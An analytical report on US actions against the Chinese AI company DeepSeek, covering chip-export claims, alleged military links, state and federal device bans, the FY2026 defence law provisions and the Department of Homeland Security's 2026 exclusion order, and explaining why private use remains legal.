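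| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Was it legal to sell to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until autumn 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | No, not after autumn 2022 |

By this estimate, DeepSeek could have lawfully acquired 50,000 of the 60,000 chips, all but the H100s. If it had H100s in China, someone probably broke the export rules. But SemiAnalysis did not publish purchase records, and DeepSeek could have rented H100s in another country without breaking the rules at the time.

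The committee's best-known evidence of smuggling came from Singapore, where it said the authorities had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But the Reuters article it cited described fraud charges, which the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The committee also noted that Nvidia books a large share of its sales to Singapore but ships less than 2% there. Nvidia says many customers use Singapore offices to handle invoices while the goods go elsewhere. That is common business practice, though it would make diversion harder to spot.

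Officials have since made more direct accusations. In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said it had seen no evidence of it. In February 2026 an unnamed Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government got this information.

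If the Blackwell claim is true, it is far more serious than the 60,000 figure, because China could never legally buy those chips. The claim is plausible, since smugglers have moved other Nvidia chips into China, but the public case depends on anonymous sources who provided no documents.

### Helping China's military

The same State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its suppliers, and that it had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters could not verify the procurement data.

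Researchers have found better evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models. In the Select Committee's January 2026 letter to the Commerce Department, Moolenaar cited a report by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, that drew on Chinese procurement records. Military hospitals and defence mobilisation planners had reportedly started using the models, and the army was testing tools built on them for command and intelligence work. Police forces were also reportedly adding the models to surveillance systems.

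This evidence reveals little about DeepSeek itself, because anyone can download its models without asking. In 2024 Chinese researchers with military links used Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence. Their use of Llama doesn't show that Meta was helping the PLA. Similarly, an army tender that names DeepSeek may only mean that a contractor must install its free model.

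A contract for DeepSeek's engineers to adapt a model for the Chinese army would be much stronger evidence. The official's claim about technology services comes closest, but the State Department did not publish the contracts or name the institutions. DeepSeek may well have done such work, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse. Such a contract would make DeepSeek a military supplier, like the American AI companies that sell their models to the Pentagon, but it would not show that DeepSeek's products harm civilian users.

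In the letter, Moolenaar mainly criticized Nvidia. Company documents showed that its engineers had helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently, and the company boasted in an internal report that V3 had needed only 2.788 million hours of H800 computing time. Nvidia had also proposed offering DeepSeek's model as a ready-made package for business customers. Moolenaar conceded that DeepSeek had looked like a civilian laboratory at the time and was on no American blacklist, and he did not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law. Nvidia replied that China has more than enough domestic chips for military use and that its army would be foolish to depend on American technology.

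The documents are good evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek get more out of weaker chips, which matters for export policy, but they do not show Nvidia helping the PLA. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar: Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (2026), blurred this distinction by saying that the army had procured Nvidia products. According to the letter itself, the army adopted DeepSeek's models, not Nvidia products.

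### Does the company's conduct put users at risk?

Suppose a small firm in Ohio runs a downloaded copy of R1 to sort its invoices. The invoices are no less safe if DeepSeek trained R1 on answers stolen from American models or on smuggled chips, and a Chinese military hospital that runs the same model doesn't gain access to them. Such conduct by DeepSeek could justify penalties, tighter chip controls or an American refusal to do business with it, all of which target the company.

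Moolenaar partly respected this distinction in his letter. He used the military evidence to argue for stricter limits on chip sales. When he asked the Commerce Department to restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States, he relied on CrowdStrike's finding about insecure code, which does concern users.

DeepSeek's conduct can still affect users in two ways. OpenAI told the Select Committee that safeguards often disappear when a developer copies a model's abilities, which could help people misuse the copy in biology or chemistry, according to the Taipei Times. Testers can measure a model's safeguards directly, as CAISI did, without knowing how DeepSeek trained it. A company that hid behind false accounts has also given people reason to distrust its promises. This matters much more for the hosted service, whose users have to trust DeepSeek with their data, than for a copy on the Ohio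 firm's own computer.

The hawks' best answer is that the harm builds up across the country even if no single user suffers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported Kratsios' complaint that copying lets foreign companies offer similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. Every American business that switches to the cheaper model takes revenue from the companies that paid for the original research and makes copying more worthwhile. Moolenaar also warned that Chinese models could become standard tools for American programmers, so one weakness would spread across many industries.

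Dependence on Chinese models would also give Beijing leverage. In October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models, Chan reported. If the restrictions took effect, American companies that had built their products on Chinese models might lose access to new versions.

Critics reply that a free download pays DeepSeek nothing and keeps working whatever Beijing decides. Businesses can usually replace one open-weight model with another, although they may have to retest their software. A ban on American use would also leave DeepSeek free to win customers in other countries, while American firms would pay more for AI than their foreign competitors. In NYU Tandon's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying*, Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, argues that a "Cold War" approach benefits nobody because people under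 pressure find different and cheaper ways to do things.

The critics are right about direct payments, but downloads still help DeepSeek. They make its models familiar to programmers, some of whom will later pay for the hosted service, and a large following makes the company more attractive to investors. It is unclear how much one more American user adds, and the hawks have not tried to measure it. Their argument is strongest for large companies and government suppliers, whose choices can set a standard for others, and it is weak for the firm in Ohio.

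## What has been banned so far, and why is private use still legal?

American bans on DeepSeek cover government equipment and networks, and people who work for the government. Private citizens and companies can still use the app or a downloaded model, because Congress has not outlawed either and the Commerce Department has not used its powers to block them.

### State bans

Texas acted first, 11 days after R1's release. New York and Virginia followed within two weeks, as Inside Global Tech reported.

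| | Texas | New York | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 January 2025 | 10 February 2025 | 11 February 2025 |
| Main reasons | Data harvesting and espionage by the Chinese Communist Party | Foreign surveillance and censorship | Possible Chinese access to data, and poor security |
| Where the ban applies | State-issued devices | State-managed devices and networks | State-issued devices, other state-owned equipment and state wireless networks |
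| Other apps | RedNote, Lemon8 and three share-trading apps | None | None, but a 2022 order already covered ByteDance and Tencent apps |

The Governor of Virginia's *Banning the Use of DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence on State Government Technology* (2025) gave state employees and contractors one day to delete DeepSeek's apps from government devices, with an exception for public safety work. It went beyond government devices by also barring everyone from using the apps over the state's wireless networks. A visitor to a state office therefore may not use DeepSeek on the building's Wi-Fi, but can legally use it on the same phone over mobile data.

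Governor Glenn Youngkin justified the order with the China Mobile code, the iPhone app's unencrypted data and the open database that Wiz found. He also cited a Cisco test in which the model blocked none of the harmful prompts. The Cisco result shows that people can misuse the model, which is a weak reason to keep it off a civil servant's phone. The other findings all concern the hosted service, so the order's ban on "applications" developed by DeepSeek fits them fairly well. It is unclear whether that word covers a downloaded model running inside another company's software.

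In the Governor of Virginia's *Governor Glenn Youngkin Bans DeepSeek AI on State Devices and State-Run Networks* (2025), Youngkin described DeepSeek as a threat to the security and safety of Virginia's citizens, though his order left them free to use it at home. As head of the state's executive branch, he could instruct agencies but not outlaw an app for everyone. A state legislature could try, but when Montana passed a law against TikTok in 2023, a federal judge blocked it before it took effect, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment and intruded on foreign policy.

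Some states later restricted other Chinese AI products. In March 2025, Alabama's governor banned DeepSeek and Manus, an AI agent from a company founded in China. In January 2026, Texas added Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and other Chinese companies to its list of prohibited technologies.

### Federal devices and the defence law

Federal agencies acted even earlier than the states. On 24 January 2025 the Navy told service members not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", for work or for personal use. This is the closest any American authority has come to banning private use, though it covers only service members. The Pentagon's IT agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January, after staff had reportedly used it for about two days. The House of Representatives then barred its staff from installing the app on official devices. NASA's memo of 31 January also covered the agency's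 data, so employees were barred from uploading NASA documents to DeepSeek even from a home laptop.

On 7 February Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. Gottheimer said there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data, but neither he nor anyone else has published such evidence. A similar Senate bill would give the White House budget office 60 days to write standards for removing the app from federal agencies, according to Congress Docket. Senator Josh Hawley's bill goes much further. It would cut American AI off from China and, according to Inside Global Tech, could effectively ban DeepSeek's models in the United States.

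Congress took a narrower route and put two prohibitions in the annual defence law, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. One covers the intelligence agencies and the other the Defense Department. Some news reports have missed the second. TechCrunch, for example, described the law as aimed at national security systems in the intelligence community, according to Bot Mutiny.

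The intelligence provision, listed as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* in AGORA's public collection of AI laws, gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards requiring agencies and their contractors to remove DeepSeek from national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security work. But it defines the target as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", so an agency could argue that the provision doesn't cover a downloaded model running on its own computers.

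The military provision closes that gap. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* covers "any artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek, which plainly includes open-weight models. It also covers AI from High-Flyer and from companies that High-Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20% of. The defense secretary had 30 days to remove all of it from the department's systems, but can grant case-by-case waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical work.

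Section 1532 also bars defence contractors from using DeepSeek's AI to perform a contract with the department, even on their own computers. For example, a shipbuilder's engineers could not use R1 while designing a part for a destroyer, but its marketing staff could use it to write advertisements for civilian ferries.

The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act bans DeepSeek from military systems but leaves other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, to the defense secretary's judgment. It requires the secretary only to "consider" issuing guidance against companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and contractors are barred from using those companies' AI only if the secretary issues that guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the rule more broadly,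 as a prohibition on AI systems from those four countries.

### What the press reported in spring 2025

Three news reports in March and April 2025 made a much wider ban look close.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 7 March that the Trump administration was considering banning DeepSeek's chatbot from government devices. The newspaper's unnamed sources said officials were also discussing whether to remove the app from American app stores and limit how American cloud providers could offer DeepSeek's models. The cloud proposal was the most far-reaching because it would have restricted open-weight models running on American servers.

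On 17 March Reuters reported that bureaus of the Commerce Department had told staff not to use DeepSeek on government equipment. ARPU's *US Commerce Department Bans China Based AI DeepSeek on Government Devices* reproduces part of the email to staff, which also barred them from viewing DeepSeek's websites. The department was acting as an employer protecting its own computers, and did not use its power to restrict private transactions with foreign technology companies.

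The New York Times reported in April that the administration was considering penalties to stop DeepSeek from buying American technology and debating whether to bar Americans from using DeepSeek's services. Of the three reports, only this one described a possible ban on private use.

The defence law and then the Homeland Security order extended the government-device ban to most of the federal government. The proposals for app stores, cloud providers and ordinary users had not become rules when the order appeared in October 2026. Chan noted that DeepSeek's models remained widely available in the United States.

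### Why a blacklisting would not end American use

The Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a foreign organisation. If the Commerce Department listed DeepSeek, American companies would need a licence to supply it with chips, software or technical help that falls under export rules. Nvidia, for example, could not lend its engineers to speed up DeepSeek's training without a licence. The listing would not forbid Americans to download a model or open the app. After Commerce listed Huawei in 2019, Americans could keep using their Huawei phones.

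A listing might still affect a few uses of the hosted service, though not ordinary ones such as asking for a recipe. An engineer who pasted unpublished technical data into the app would be sending it to a listed company, which could count as an export that needs a licence.

The ICTS rules, which cover information and communications technology, would let Commerce go further. They rest on a 2019 executive order and apply to technology from companies that a foreign adversary owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. DeepSeek qualifies because it is in China, so Commerce would not have to prove that it is "state-controlled". Commerce could prohibit transactions involving DeepSeek's technology, or set conditions on them, if it found that they posed an undue or unacceptable risk.

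Commerce used this power against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, in June 2024. It barred Kaspersky from selling its software to Americans and, starting that September, from sending them updates. It did not penalise people who kept the software they already had. Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky products in 2017, almost seven years before the commercial ban.

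A similar order against DeepSeek's hosted service would be fairly easy to enforce, but courts might block it. Commerce could bar the company from serving American customers and app stores from carrying its app. However, the ICTS rules draw on an emergency-powers law that does not let the president block the exchange of "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Congress later passed a separate law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. DeepSeek or its users could argue that the "informational materials" exception also covers a chatbot's answers or model weights, and it is hard to predict whether they would win.

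### The 2026 push for wider restrictions

The administration's relations with Beijing have also delayed restrictions. In June 2026 it put off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies that it considered national security risks, according to Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), which cited unnamed sources. They said the aim was to avoid escalating tensions with China. If so, the delay is little indication of how strong officials thought the evidence was, because they had apparently already judged the companies to be risks and then put diplomacy first.

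Pressure for restrictions revived in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, technology investors who have advised Trump on AI, objected to restrictions.

Supporters of a wider ban would have to overcome a large difference in price. When R1 came out, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A business that generated a billion tokens a month would have paid about $2,200 for R1 and $60,000 for o1. Prices have changed since then, but a company that runs an open-weight model still pays only for computing power, which several American cloud companies compete to sell.

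A ban on the downloadable R1 model would also be hard to enforce. A government can ban an app by ordering Apple and Google to remove it and DeepSeek to stop serving Americans, but nobody can recall files that people have already copied to thousands of private computers. R1's licence lets anyone share it, rename it or train it further, and a modified copy may have a new name and give different answers. The government could order American websites to stop hosting the official files, but users could get them from foreign sites or from each other.

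Officials who favour restrictions have answered that procurement rules and pressure on companies may be enough. This is plausible for large businesses such as banks and cloud providers, which have lawyers, regulators and often government customers, and will probably drop a cheap model if using it might lose them a contract. It is much less plausible for students and small start-ups, and these measures would not stop criminals.

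### Homeland Security's Order 2026-01

The broadest federal restriction so far is the Department of Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have. The signed order in the Federal Register lists 24 July 2026 as its original release date, though some reports date it to 26 June. The department filed the notice on 19 October and published it the next day, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026).

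The order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets a council of federal agencies review a supplier and recommend its exclusion. The homeland security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the defense secretary for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. The government had used the law publicly once before, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. That order covered only intelligence contracts and systems holding certain highly classified information, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC issues first FASCSA exclusion order* (2025). It also took effect more than two months before the public learned of it.

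Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order covers DeepSeek, its affiliates and third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not cover national security systems or systems that hold the most tightly controlled intelligence. It also does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times noted.

An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must request an exception in writing within 60 days and give a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical part of its work. CISA approves or rejects the request. Bot Mutiny noted that the notice does not explain how to count the 60 days. If they ran from 24 July, the deadline passed on 22 September, four weeks before publication. That would matter little to agencies that received the order in July, but more to a supplier that learned only in October that its product was affected and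 wanted an agency to request an exception.

The department relied mostly on evidence about the hosted service. It cited DeepSeek's privacy policy, the Select Committee's report and NowSecure's study of the iPhone app, and warned that prompts from government staff or vendors could give Beijing useful intelligence about Americans or federal programmes. Mullin's order says only that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is weak support for removing downloaded copies, although an agency can reasonably demand more certainty about its own software than a private buyer would.

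The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" will cause the most trouble, because the department did not define it. It surely covers a tool that sends text to DeepSeek's programming interface, and probably one built on a copy of R1 in an American data centre. It could also cover R1 1776, a version of R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese censorship. Read literally, it might even cover a payroll program whose developers used DeepSeek to help write the code.

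Agencies cannot reliably apply the broadest reading. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party uses of DeepSeek are hard to track. An agency can look for network traffic to DeepSeek's servers, and the order encourages this until removal is complete. But a downloaded model sends no such traffic, and finished code seldom shows which chatbot helped write it. In practice, agencies will have to ask their suppliers and rely on their answers.

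Within hours, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning complained of "overstretching" national security and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. The headline on Chan's article attributes the complaint to DeepSeek, but the company had not commented. The notice appeared about four weeks before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen. Diplomacy had reportedly delayed the blacklisting, but it did not prevent the ban on government use.

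The order may still change what private companies do. The Star's *Washington's DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that experts think it could influence which models software firms and cloud providers choose. A firm that sells the same product to a federal agency and a dental chain would have to maintain two versions to keep using DeepSeek for the dental chain, and many firms will find it cheaper to drop DeepSeek for all customers.
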